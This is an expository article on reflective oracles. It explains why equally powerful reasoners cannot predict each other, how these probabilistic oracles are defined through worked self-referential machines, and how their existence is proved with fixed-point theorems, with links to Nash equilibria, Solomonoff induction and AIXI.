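# Reflective oracles: probabilistic prediction among agents that reason about themselves and each other

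## Why equally powerful reasoners cannot simply simulate each other

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that predicts the output of computer programs, including programs that consult the device. Given a program and a number p, it answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and in borderline cases it may answer at random. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced it in the mid-2010s, in work supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the theory of artificial agents. No ordinary program can do what the oracle does, but the oracle lets theorists describe a world that contains several ideal reasoners of equal power, each with correct beliefs about itself and the others, and work out how they behave.

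Decision theory and game theory both start from an agent that *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) calls a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Such an agent may not know which of many possible worlds it lives in, but for any one of those worlds it can deduce exactly what each of its available actions would bring about. Real agents fall short of this because they have limited time and memory. More surprisingly, even unlimited time and memory are not enough once the world contains a second agent of the same kind.

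### Two programs play Matching Pennies

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins a dollar if the coins match, and player B wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's complete source code. Each predicts the other's move and then plays the move that wins against it. If the coins match, B would have won by switching, so B's prediction was wrong. If the coins differ, the same is true of A. The two players therefore cannot both predict correctly.

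If A and B each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever outputs a move. A's simulation of B contains a simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on without end. A could avoid this by stopping after a fixed number of steps and guessing. But A would then always finish, so a B with a larger step budget could run A to the end and beat it. A step limit therefore lets the more powerful program predict the other, but it doesn't help when the two are equally powerful.

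Two programs can each have the other's full code without being infinitely long, because neither needs to contain a literal copy of the other. Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, guarantees that a program can obtain its own full text and compute with it, a trick programmers call quining. Suppose a routine e accepts any text x, assembles the new text "run x on x", and then does something with the result. When e is run on its own text, the whole program is "run e on e", which is also the text it assembles. The program therefore obtains a complete copy of itself, although nobody wrote one into it. For two players, each routine accepts two texts, x and y, and assembles both "run x on x and y" and "run y on x and y". If each routine starts with the texts of both, each player obtains its own code and its opponent's.

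Economists had noticed the difficulty long before. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) imagined a game that opens with the players exchanging their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete designs. In the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he grants that a universal Turing machine, which can run any other program, can predict the opposing machines, but says that no machine can make such perfect predictions while it is itself one of the players. By contrast, an onlooker can run two programs that eventually move and see what they do, because nothing in those programs depends on what the onlooker expects.

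### The liar program, and why a stronger oracle does not help

No method, even one cleverer than running the code, can correctly predict the output of every program without looping. Suppose someone has a procedure that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and always reports the program's output correctly. We could then write a program L that obtains its own text by quining, applies the procedure to that text, and outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Whatever the procedure answers about L is false, so no such procedure can exist. Logicians call this style of argument diagonalization. Strachey (1965) used it in *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*, to show that no program can always tell whether other programs ever stop.

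The argument assumes only that the procedure covers every program and that programs can call it, so it matters little whether a program could carry out the procedure. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that a machine can query and that replies in a single step, even when no program could work out the answer. A halting oracle tells whether an ordinary program ever stops. A machine with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program by checking whether it stops and, if it does, running it. But a version of L that uses the halting oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle does not cover it. One can postulate a second oracle for machines that use the first, a third for machines that use the second, and so on, but at every level there is a liar program with access to that level's oracle. In Matching Pennies, a player one level up always beats a player one level down,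 but two players at the same level still face the original problem of predicting each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents reflective oracles as the alternative to this infinite hierarchy.

A similar gap appears in the economics of repeated games. Economists often model players with limited reasoning power as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find it, although a Turing machine always can. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame found that the gap remains when the players are modeled as Turing machines from the start.

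### Mixed strategies, and players as special objects

Game theory has its own way to avoid the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game in the standard way, as a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that scores every combination of actions. A pure strategy picks one action, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

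Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but it has one when players can randomize. Suppose B shows heads with probability q. Then A wins with probability q by showing heads and with probability 1 − q by showing tails. If q is above 1/2, A's only best response is always to show heads. B's only best response to that is always to show tails, which makes q equal to 0 and contradicts the assumption. The same argument with heads and tails swapped rules out any q below 1/2. At q = 1/2, both of A's actions do equally well, and B has no reason to change exactly when A also tosses a fair coin. So the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. Each can correctly predict that the other will show heads with probability 1/2, but neither can use this prediction to improve their chance of winning. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and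 actions has at least one equilibrium when players can randomize.

The meaning of the probabilities is disputed. One interpretation is that the player actually uses a randomizing device to choose. Another is that the player's choice is definite and the probabilities describe how unsure the opponents are about it.

Fallenstein and colleagues object instead that game theory requires a list of all the players and then treats them by rules that apply to nothing else. In the real world, players are physical objects like rocks and clouds, and they follow the same laws of nature. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, had already urged much the same view, that someone making a decision should treat other agents' acts as facts about an uncertain world, on a par with chance events and natural disasters. But a decision-maker who takes this view still needs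 a way to assign probabilities to those acts. If the environment is a program and the other players are parts of it, predicting what they will do means predicting programs, which leads to the same regress.

Letting the programs toss coins does not help by itself. Suppose a procedure reports, for any coin-tossing program, the exact probability r that the program outputs 1. A new liar program queries the procedure for its own r and outputs 1 if r is below one half, and 0 otherwise. If r is below one half, the program always outputs 1, so r should have been 1. Otherwise it always outputs 0, so r should have been 0. *Reflective Oracles* avoids this contradiction by letting the oracle toss coins as well, and by limiting queries to whether a probability lies above a given threshold.

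### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The theory of ideal prediction runs into the same wall, with a predictor and a source of data in place of the two players.

A probabilistic Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless supply of fair coin tosses. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses such a machine T to generate bits. Given the string σ of bits so far, T outputs the next bit a with probability λ(a | σ), and multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string. The machine may also run forever without output. If at the first step it outputs 0 with probability 1/2, outputs 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever, then the probabilities of the two one-bit strings add up to only 3/4. An assignment ν of probabilities to strings that allows such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. It satisfies ν(σ) ≥ ν(σ0) +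 ν(σ1), whereas a probability measure requires equality.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a weighted mixture of all such sources. Each semimeasure ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest description, and the predictor is the weighted sum ξ. Since no term of the sum is negative, ξ(σ) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(σ) for every string σ and every ν in the class. This property is called dominance. If a predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, then dominance implies that ξ's total loss never exceeds ν's by more than K(ν) bits, however long the sequence is. For example, if the true source can be described in 300 bits, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 300 bits more than a predictor that knew the source from the start.

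No algorithm can compute ξ. Kusum explains that the class has to contain leaky semimeasures because no algorithm can list the computable probability measures, but one can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose values a program can approximate from below. The sum ξ belongs to this larger class. Its predictions are ratios of its values and are in general only limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce guesses that eventually settle, but with no known bound on how long that takes.

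A source could work out which bit ξ considers less likely and output that bit. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, remark that one could do this to a real-world predictor. This source cannot be among Solomonoff's hypotheses. If it were, then by dominance ξ would always give the string that actually appears at least some fixed positive probability. But ξ gives each bit of that string a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the first n bits is at most 2^(−n), which eventually falls below any fixed positive number. The 300-bit guarantee therefore does not cover the case in which the world contains the predictor.

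Giving both sides the same deterministic oracle does not solve the problem. Kusum notes that the best predictor for sources with oracle A needs the next stronger oracle, and that if the sources get that oracle too, the best predictor needs a still stronger one. Fallenstein and colleagues also consider a simpler fix, an oracle that returns a program's output if the program halts and an arbitrary bit if it loops. This fails for a program that queries the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite.

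AIXI is the corresponding ideal for an agent that acts. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) recounts how Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent that may affect an unknown environment and tries to maximize its reward. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that turn actions into observations and rewards. It gives shorter programs more weight and updates the weights using the history so far. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward under this weighted mixture of programs.

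AIXI's mixture ranges over lower semicomputable environments, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI itself is not even limit computable. They also found a limit-computable version that comes within a chosen margin ε of the best expected reward, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this version is still not lower semicomputable. An environment that contains a second AIXI, or even this near-optimal version, therefore lies outside the class. When two AIXIs play Matching Pennies, neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* gives this inability to model a game against another AIXI as the example of what the theory fails to capture.

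### From probabilistic logic to oracle machines

The solution came from logic. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that an expressive formal language cannot contain its own truth predicate, because one could then construct a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true". Christiano thought a language might contain its own probability function instead. He brought the idea to a MIRI workshop, where it began to work after several failed versions. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, announced the result that March.

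Their reflection principle concerns a function P that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". Take a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and hence to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and hence 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. So P(G) must be exactly 0.3. P then assigns probability 1 to the sentence that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but the principle does not settle whether P(G) is below 0.3. The principle therefore gives P arbitrarily precise, but not exact, information about its own probabilities. The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem closely related to the one behind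 Nash's result, and gives no method for computing P.

Fallenstein took up both halves of this in 2014, in forum posts on what she called topological truth predicates. Working in the language of set theory, she described agents that reason about one another using a randomized near-substitute for a truth predicate. They avoid the liar paradox by randomizing, as players do in Matching Pennies. Christiano commented that the idea would be easier to follow with Turing machines than with set theory, and that he had discussed such a version with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Taylor that April. According to Taylor's *Forum Digest* (posted as jessicata, 2015), Fallenstein then recast the construction in terms of oracle machines, at first requiring the oracle to answer 0 about any program that does not halt under every possible oracle. She later dropped that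 rule and left the answers about non-halting programs partly arbitrary, which made Solomonoff induction much simpler to formulate.

In 2015, *Reflective Oracles* defined these oracles, proved that they exist, and showed that agents who choose with the oracle's help play Nash equilibria. In another paper that year, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor built versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI that run on machines with a reflective oracle. The hypotheses these versions consider include other such machines.

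## What a reflective oracle answers, with small cases worked out

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a machine T, an input string x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The machine is an ordinary program with two extra instructions, one that tosses a coin and one that queries the oracle. The query asks whether T, run on x with this same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no.

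### The two conditions

Suppose first that T always halts and outputs 0 or 1, and let r be the probability that it outputs 1. Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions on every query about such a machine:

- If r > p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If r < p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

When r equals p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or randomize between them with any probabilities. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 at threshold 0.29 and 0 at threshold 0.31, and its answer is unconstrained only at exactly 0.3.

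Many programs sometimes run forever, so the definition needs a more general form. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, write it in terms of two probabilities, P(1) that the machine outputs 1 and P(0) that it outputs 0, which may add up to less than 1:

- If P(1) > p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If P(0) > 1 − p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

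For a machine that always halts, P(0) is 1 − r, so the second condition again applies exactly when r < p. For other machines, the oracle may give either answer at any threshold from P(1) to 1 − P(0). The width of this range is the probability that the machine never produces an output. For the leaky machine in the discussion of Solomonoff induction, with P(0) = 1/2 and P(1) = 1/4, the oracle must answer 1 at thresholds below 1/4 and 0 at thresholds above 1/2, but may give either answer from 1/4 to 1/2.

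Because of this freedom, the obvious test for whether a program G ever stops does not work. The test is to write a machine that runs G and then outputs 1, and to query the oracle about that machine at the threshold 1/2. The oracle must answer 1 if G stops, but it may also answer 1 if G runs forever, because P(1) and P(0) are then both 0.

Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same query, so a machine that makes one query twice may get two different answers. One number for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1, therefore describes the oracle's behavior completely.

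### Three machines that ask about themselves

The conditions are easiest to understand through machines that query the oracle about their own output. In each case below, the machine M obtains its own source code by quining, takes no input, and queries the oracle only on (M, 1/2). Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query, and let r again be the probability that M outputs 1. M's code determines r as a function of a. Reflectivity requires a = 1 if r is above 1/2 and a = 0 if r is below 1/2.

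The liar outputs 1 − O(M, 1/2), the opposite of the oracle's answer, so r = 1 − a. If r were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 and M would always output 0, which makes r equal to 0. If r were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0 and M would always output 1, which makes r equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2, and therefore a must be too. As Leike and colleagues point out, this means every reflective oracle must answer this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

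Another program can still use the oracle to learn that the liar's output is close to a fair coin toss, because the oracle always answers 1 at the threshold 0.49 and always answers 0 at 0.51. The liar outputs 1 with probability 1/2 because 1/2 is the threshold in its own query. If it queries (M, 0.9) instead, the same argument gives r = 0.9 and a = 0.1, so the oracle's probability of answering 1 is not an estimate of the machine's probability of outputting 1.

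The truth-teller outputs O(M, 1/2) unchanged, so r = a. If the oracle always answers 1, then M always outputs 1, and the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is correct for the same reason. A fair coin also works, because r is then exactly 1/2 and the oracle may randomize. No other value works. For example, if a were 0.7, r would also be 0.7, which is above 1/2 and would require a = 1. The truth-teller thus has exactly three solutions, 0, 1/2 and 1, and different reflective oracles can use different ones. The definition doesn't favor any of them, which becomes a problem when agents' choices depend on the answer.

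The third machine queries (M, 1/2) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. Since the calls are independent, r = (1 − a)². If r were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, and M would never output 1. If r were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, and M would always output 1. So r is again 1/2, which gives (1 − a)² = 1/2 and

a = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293.

This number is irrational, even though every threshold in the machine's text is rational. No fixed number of fair coin tosses can therefore produce an event with this probability. If the oracle instead repeated its first answer on the second call, r would be 1 − a and the solution would again be 1/2.

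A machine can't avoid the oracle's randomness by calling it more often. If it outputs 1 only when k calls all return 0, the solution is a = 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is about 0.067 for ten calls. The oracle then returns 0 on most calls, but all ten calls return 0 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues note that if a machine makes at most a fixed number of calls, its probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities. This polynomial has degree one for the liar and the truth-teller, and degree two for the two-call machine.

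The probability with which the oracle randomizes one answer can also determine other answers completely. Let M be the two-call machine, and let N be a machine that queries (M, 1/2) once and outputs the result. N outputs 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2. This number is irrational, so no rational threshold equals it, and the oracle must answer 1 to every query about N with a threshold below 0.2928… and 0 to every query with a threshold above it.

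The result changes if the liar can run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 when the oracle answers 0 to (M, 1/2), and loops when the oracle answers 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, then P(1) = 1 − a and P(0) = 0. If a were below 1/2, P(1) would be above 1/2, which would require a = 1, a contradiction. If a is 1/2 or more, neither condition applies, because P(1) is at most 1/2 and P(0) is zero. Every value of a from 1/2 to 1 is therefore consistent, including a = 1, where the machine never halts.

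These calculations deal with one machine at a time, whereas the existence proof covers all queries at once.

### Turning the answers into probabilities

A predictor needs probabilities that add up to 1, but those of a machine that sometimes runs forever add up to less. Leike and colleagues use the oracle to obtain suitable probabilities by binary search, a procedure they call completing the machine's semimeasure. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly queries the oracle at the midpoint, keeping the upper half if the answer is 1 and the lower half if it is 0. For a machine with r = 0.3, the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16 give the answers 0, 1, 0 and 0, which leaves the interval from 0.25 to 0.3125. After n queries the interval has length 2^(−n). The search passes the machine's text to the oracle without running the machine, so it cannot get stuck when the machine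 loops.

If r is exactly 1/2, the first answer may be random. If that answer is 1, all later answers are 0 and the search approaches 1/2 from above. If it is 0, all later answers are 1 and the search approaches 1/2 from below. So for a machine that always halts, the search always converges to r, though the steps it takes may be random.

When the machine may run forever, the limit can be random. This happens with the earlier machine, which outputs 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, if the oracle tosses a fair coin at every threshold from 1/4 to 1/2.

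- With probability 1/2, the first answer, at the threshold 1/2, is 1. All later thresholds are above 1/2, so all later answers are 0 and the search converges to 1/2.
- With probability 1/4, the first two answers, at 1/2 and 1/4, are both 0. All later thresholds are below 1/4, so the search converges to 1/4.
- With probability 1/4, the first answer is 0 and the second is 1. All later thresholds lie between 1/4 and 1/2, where every answer is a coin toss, so the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.

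Leike and colleagues define the completed probability of 1 as the average of the limit. Here it is 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/4 · 3/8 = 13/32 (about 0.41), and the completed probability of 0 is the remaining 19/32. For every machine, the completed probabilities are at least as large as the machine's own, here 1/4 for 1 and 1/2 for 0, because the limit always lies between P(1) and 1 − P(0). Completion therefore divides the probability of running forever between the two outputs.

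A program can also produce outputs with the completed probabilities without finishing the search. Fallenstein and colleagues gave a short procedure for this in a July 2015 talk. At each step of the search, the program tosses a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer at the current threshold and stops. On tails, it uses the answer to choose the next threshold and continues. It therefore outputs the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The answers are the binary digits of the completed probability of 1, and those digits have the same weights, so the program outputs 1 with exactly that probability. It needs two queries on average, and it halts with probability 1 even if the original machine never does.

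### One crossover value for each machine

A random limit is awkward because a program that runs the search twice on the same machine can get two different numbers. The looser definition even allows the oracle to answer 0 at the threshold 0.3 and 1 at the threshold 0.45, as if the probability were both below 0.3 and above 0.45. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show that a program can still find the average limit. The program writes a second machine that always halts and outputs 1 with the completed probability, then runs the search on that machine instead.

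Their preferred solution is a stricter definition. In a step reflective oracle, each machine and input has a single crossover value q, which satisfies

P(1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(0).

The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above q, and may randomize only at q. The binary search then always converges to q, and the completed probabilities are q for output 1 and 1 − q for output 0. For a machine that always halts, q equals r, so the solutions for the liar, the truth-teller and the two-call machine stay the same. For the machine with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, q can be any number from 1/4 to 1/2, but a given oracle must use the same q at every threshold.

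Wyeth and colleagues attribute the stricter version to Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano. The existence proof in *Reflective Oracles* constructs a single crossover value for each machine, but the paper states the looser conditions for machines that may not halt. More recent work, including *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and Kusum, uses the single value from the start.

With a step oracle, a program can find q to within a millionth in twenty queries. But it cannot in general determine, with any number of queries, whether q is exactly 1/2 or only very close to it, because the oracle may give either answer at q itself. The liar that defeats exact probability reports would need that test, so it cannot be built with this oracle.

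A step oracle assigns a crossover value to each combination of machine text and input, so machines with the same output probabilities can have different crossovers. For example, two different programs that both run forever have output probabilities of zero, yet one may have crossover 0 and the other crossover 1. Wyeth and colleagues show that if a program loops on every input and never queries the oracle, then for any assignment of crossover values to its inputs, some reflective oracle uses those values. If we treat each input as the string of bits so far, the completed program can therefore follow any probability measure on infinite bit strings, including measures that no algorithm can compute. No single oracle achieves this for all measures, because there are only countably many programs and uncountably many measures.

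### Long outputs and larger alphabets

A query to a single-bit oracle concerns only one bit of output, but a hypothesis about the world usually has to produce an endless stream of bits. In the forum post *Multibit reflective oracles*, Fallenstein therefore lets a query ask whether a machine's output begins with a given string with probability above p. The machines write bits in sequence on a tape and cannot erase them. If a machine stops writing, the oracle behaves as if the rest of the stream came from some fixed probability distribution. The post adds that this oracle is no more powerful than a single-bit one, because Marcello Herreshoff had found a way to build it from a single-bit oracle.

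A follow-up post, *Single bit reflective oracles are enough*, made those tricks unnecessary by changing the hypotheses instead of the oracle. Each hypothesis becomes a machine that takes the bits so far and outputs only the next bit. A binary search with single-bit queries gives each bit's probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole string. The same approach works for an agent's environment. The machine takes the history of actions and observations, and the bits of the next observation already produced, and outputs the next bit of that observation.

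Some problems, such as rock-paper-scissors with its three moves, are still easier to state with more than two symbols. Wyeth and colleagues extend the definition by adding a symbol to each query, so that the oracle answers whether the machine outputs that symbol with probability above p. Each symbol then has its own crossover value, which must be at least the probability that the machine outputs it. With two symbols, the crossover for 1 also determines the probability of 0, but three separate crossovers need not form a probability distribution. If each symbol only had to obey the binary rule, a machine that never halts could have a crossover of 1 for all three symbols, for a total of 3. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require the crossovers to add up to 1.

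Suppose a machine outputs rock with probability 0.2, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.1, and runs forever with probability 0.4. The crossovers 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would be acceptable, since each is at least the machine's probability of outputting that symbol and they add up to 1. The looser binary definition is hard to extend in this way because it doesn't guarantee a single value for each symbol to add.

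Players in a game may also have different sets of moves, and an agent's actions and observations usually use different symbols. Giving each set its own oracle fails, because each oracle would have to answer queries about machines that use the others. Wyeth and colleagues instead keep one oracle for all the symbols and require the crossovers to add up to 1 within each set. The symbol in a query then determines which set the output should come from. If a machine outputs a symbol from the wrong set, the oracle treats this like a failure to halt and distributes that probability among the symbols of the right set.

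## Why a reflective oracle exists

The liar was easy to solve because its output depends on a single answer. A full oracle has to answer every query about every machine, and each answer can change the outputs that other answers describe. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists by treating the whole oracle as one unknown and applying a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a suitable transformation maps some point to itself.

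### Two tables and the rules that connect them

The unknowns are two infinite tables of numbers between 0 and 1. The entry query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about machine M at threshold p. The entry eval(M) is meant to be the probability that M outputs 1. A "machine" here includes the current contents of its tapes, so the input is part of M, and a program halfway through a computation counts as another machine with its own entry.

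For any pair of tables, even a badly wrong one, the proof defines which new pairs count as updates of it. The new query entries depend on the old eval entries:

- If eval(M) > p, the new query(M, p) is 1.
- If eval(M) < p, the new query(M, p) is 0.
- If eval(M) = p, the new query(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

The new eval entries come from looking one step ahead in the computation. M's first step is one of four kinds:

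- An ordinary step turns M into another machine N. The new eval(M) is the old eval(N).
- A coin toss turns M into N with probability c and into N′ otherwise. The new eval(M) is c · eval(N) + (1 − c) · eval(N′).
- M halts. The new eval(M) is 1 if the output is 1, 0 if the output is 0, and any number from 0 to 1 if the output is something else.
- M queries the oracle about (K, p), and becomes N if the answer is 0 and N′ if the answer is 1. With q = query(K, p), the new eval(M) is (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′).

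A fixed point is a pair of tables that counts as an update of itself. Repeated updates may not lead to one. For the liar, let a be query(M, 1/2) and e be eval(M), and ignore the steps in which the liar assembles its own text. An update replaces e with 1 − a, and replaces a with 1 if e was above 1/2 and with 0 if e was below. If a and e both start at 0, the pair (a, e) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), and repeats this cycle forever without reaching the fixed point, a = e = 1/2.

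### From a fixed point to an oracle

Suppose we have a fixed point, and let the oracle answer 1 to each query (M, p) with probability query(M, p). This oracle is reflective if eval(M) is accurate enough about what M does. The proof shows by induction that for every machine M and every number of steps t,

P(M outputs 1 within t steps) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0 within t steps).

At t = 0 no machine has output anything, so the claim is only that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. Now suppose the bounds hold for every machine at some t. If M halts at its first step, the halting rule gives the bounds directly. Otherwise M turns into other machines, and whatever they output within t steps, M outputs within t + 1. Since eval(M) averages their entries using the actual probabilities of reaching them, the bounds also hold for M at t + 1. (The paper words the upper bound as the probability that M returns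 something other than 0 within the time limit. That cannot be right, since it would force every entry to be 0 at t = 0.)

For an oracle call, the weights are correct because the oracle answers with the probabilities in the query table. This step also assumes that calls are independent. If the oracle's answers depended on its earlier ones, what N did next could also depend on them, and the single number eval(N) could not describe it.

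Letting t grow gives

P(1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(0).

These are the limits on a machine's crossover value, so eval(M) can serve as the crossover, and the query rules then make the oracle reflective. For a machine that stays in the same configuration forever, the one-step rule reduces to eval(M) = eval(M), so any crossover value works.

### Why a fixed point exists

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every continuous map from a closed ball to itself maps some point to itself. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself must meet the diagonal. Kakutani extended the theorem to maps that assign a set of points to each point, and Ky Fan extended Kakutani's version to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. Fan's theorem concerns a map that assigns each point of a compact, convex set a non-empty, closed, convex subset of that set. If the map has a closed graph, some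 point belongs to the subset assigned to it. In the proof that a reflective oracle exists, each point is a pair of tables, and the map assigns each pair the set of its updates.

The space of pairs of tables is convex because averaging two pairs entry by entry gives another pair with entries between 0 and 1. It is compact because every infinite sequence of pairs has a subsequence in which every entry converges. Since there are only countably many machines and thresholds, we can list the entries in order. We can then choose a subsequence in which the first entry converges, a subsequence of that in which the second entry also converges, and so on. Every entry converges in the sequence formed from the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on.

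Each new entry has a single rule that depends only on the old tables, so the rules cannot conflict and every pair of tables has at least one update. Each rule either fixes the new entry or allows the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the set of updates is closed and convex.

A closed graph means that if a sequence of pairs converges, and a sequence of their updates converges too, the limit of the updates is an update of the limit. The eval rules satisfy this because they only add and multiply a few old entries. For the query rules, suppose eval(M) is above p in the limit. Then it is above p from some point in the sequence onward, so the new answers are all 1 from there and so is their limit. The same argument works when eval(M) is below p. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, the new answers may converge to any number, which the rule allows. In a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles*, Wyeth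 points out that checking this with sequences requires a space whose convergence comes from a distance, which holds here because the tables have countably many entries.

The proof would fail if every answer had to be 0 or 1 with certainty. When eval(M) equals p, the set of allowed new answers would then be {0, 1}, which isn't convex. Always answering 0 in this case would restore convexity, but the graph would no longer be closed, because the answers would all be 1 as eval(M) approached p from above, while the answer at the limit would have to be 0. No other theorem could prove that a deterministic version exists, because the liar has no consistent deterministic answer.

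Fan's theorem doesn't provide a way to find the tables, but Leike and colleagues later gave an algorithm whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle. Their proof that the algorithm can always continue still uses the existence theorem.

The proof needs only a small change for machines with more than two output symbols. Wyeth and colleagues make eval(M) a probability distribution over the symbols instead of a single number. An average of distributions is also a distribution, so the crossovers still add up to 1 after every update. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same two tables and Fan's theorem for a related oracle, whose answers must match the predictions of a universal predictor that itself uses the oracle.

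### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove a stronger theorem. For any set R of queries and any oracle O, there is an oracle that is reflective on R and has the same answer probabilities as O on all other queries. The proof changes only the rule for queries outside R, where the new entry is always O's probability of answering 1. Since this is a constant, the set of updates is still non-empty, closed and convex, and the graph is still closed. If some answers copied from O are false, the answers to queries in R still correctly describe machines that sometimes receive those false answers.

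If we choose the copied answers well, the oracle is reflective on every query. For the truth-teller, we can fix the probability of answering 1 to (M, 1/2) at any of its three solutions, 0, 1/2 or 1, and put every other query in R. The truth-teller's output depends only on the fixed answer, so that answer stays correct however the oracle answers the other queries. Each of the three solutions therefore occurs in some reflective oracle.

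The same argument works for any set of machines that query the oracle only about each other. Wyeth and colleagues show that any consistent answers for such a set can be extended to a full reflective oracle. They compare this to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis.

### Finite sets of queries as games

Nash's theorem is enough to prove existence for some finite sets of queries. Suppose a set contains n queries, (M₁, p₁) to (Mₙ, pₙ), and each machine in it makes at most B oracle calls, all on queries from the same set. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the set into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each of whom chooses action 0 or 1.

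Each query has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. Main player i receives utility pᵢ for playing 0. Its expected utility for playing 1 should equal the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1. In equilibrium, the player then always plays 1 if this probability is above pᵢ and always plays 0 if it is below, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires.

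A machine can make the same query several times. With two calls, its probability of outputting 1 can involve x², where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1. But a player acts only once, so a player's expected payoff can contain products of different players' probabilities but no squares. The construction therefore gives each main player B copy players to take the place of B separate calls to the oracle. The copies act independently but must play 1 with the same probability as the main player.

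Each copy player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against an auxiliary player, which forces the copy player to play 1 with the same probability as the main player. The copy player wins 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's. The auxiliary player wins 1 if its action matches the main player's and differs from the copy player's. Let x be the probability that the main player plays 1, and y the probability that the copy player does. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is x(1 − y) from playing 1 and (1 − x)y from playing 0, so playing 1 is better by x − y. If x were above y in an equilibrium, the auxiliary player would always play 1, and so would the copy player. Then y would be 1, and x could not be above it. If x were below y, both would always play 0, so y would be 0 and x could not be below it. So x = y in every equilibrium.

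The liar makes one call, so n = 1 and B = 1, and its game has three players. The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. It gets 1 for playing 1 if the copy player plays 0, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each of the three players plays 0 or 1 with probability 1/2.

The two-call machine has n = 1 and B = 2, which gives five players. The main player again gets 1/2 for playing 0, but it now gets 1 for playing 1 only if both copy players play 0. In equilibrium, the main player and both copy players play 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2, the same irrational number as before, and the two auxiliary players each play 1 with probability 1/2.

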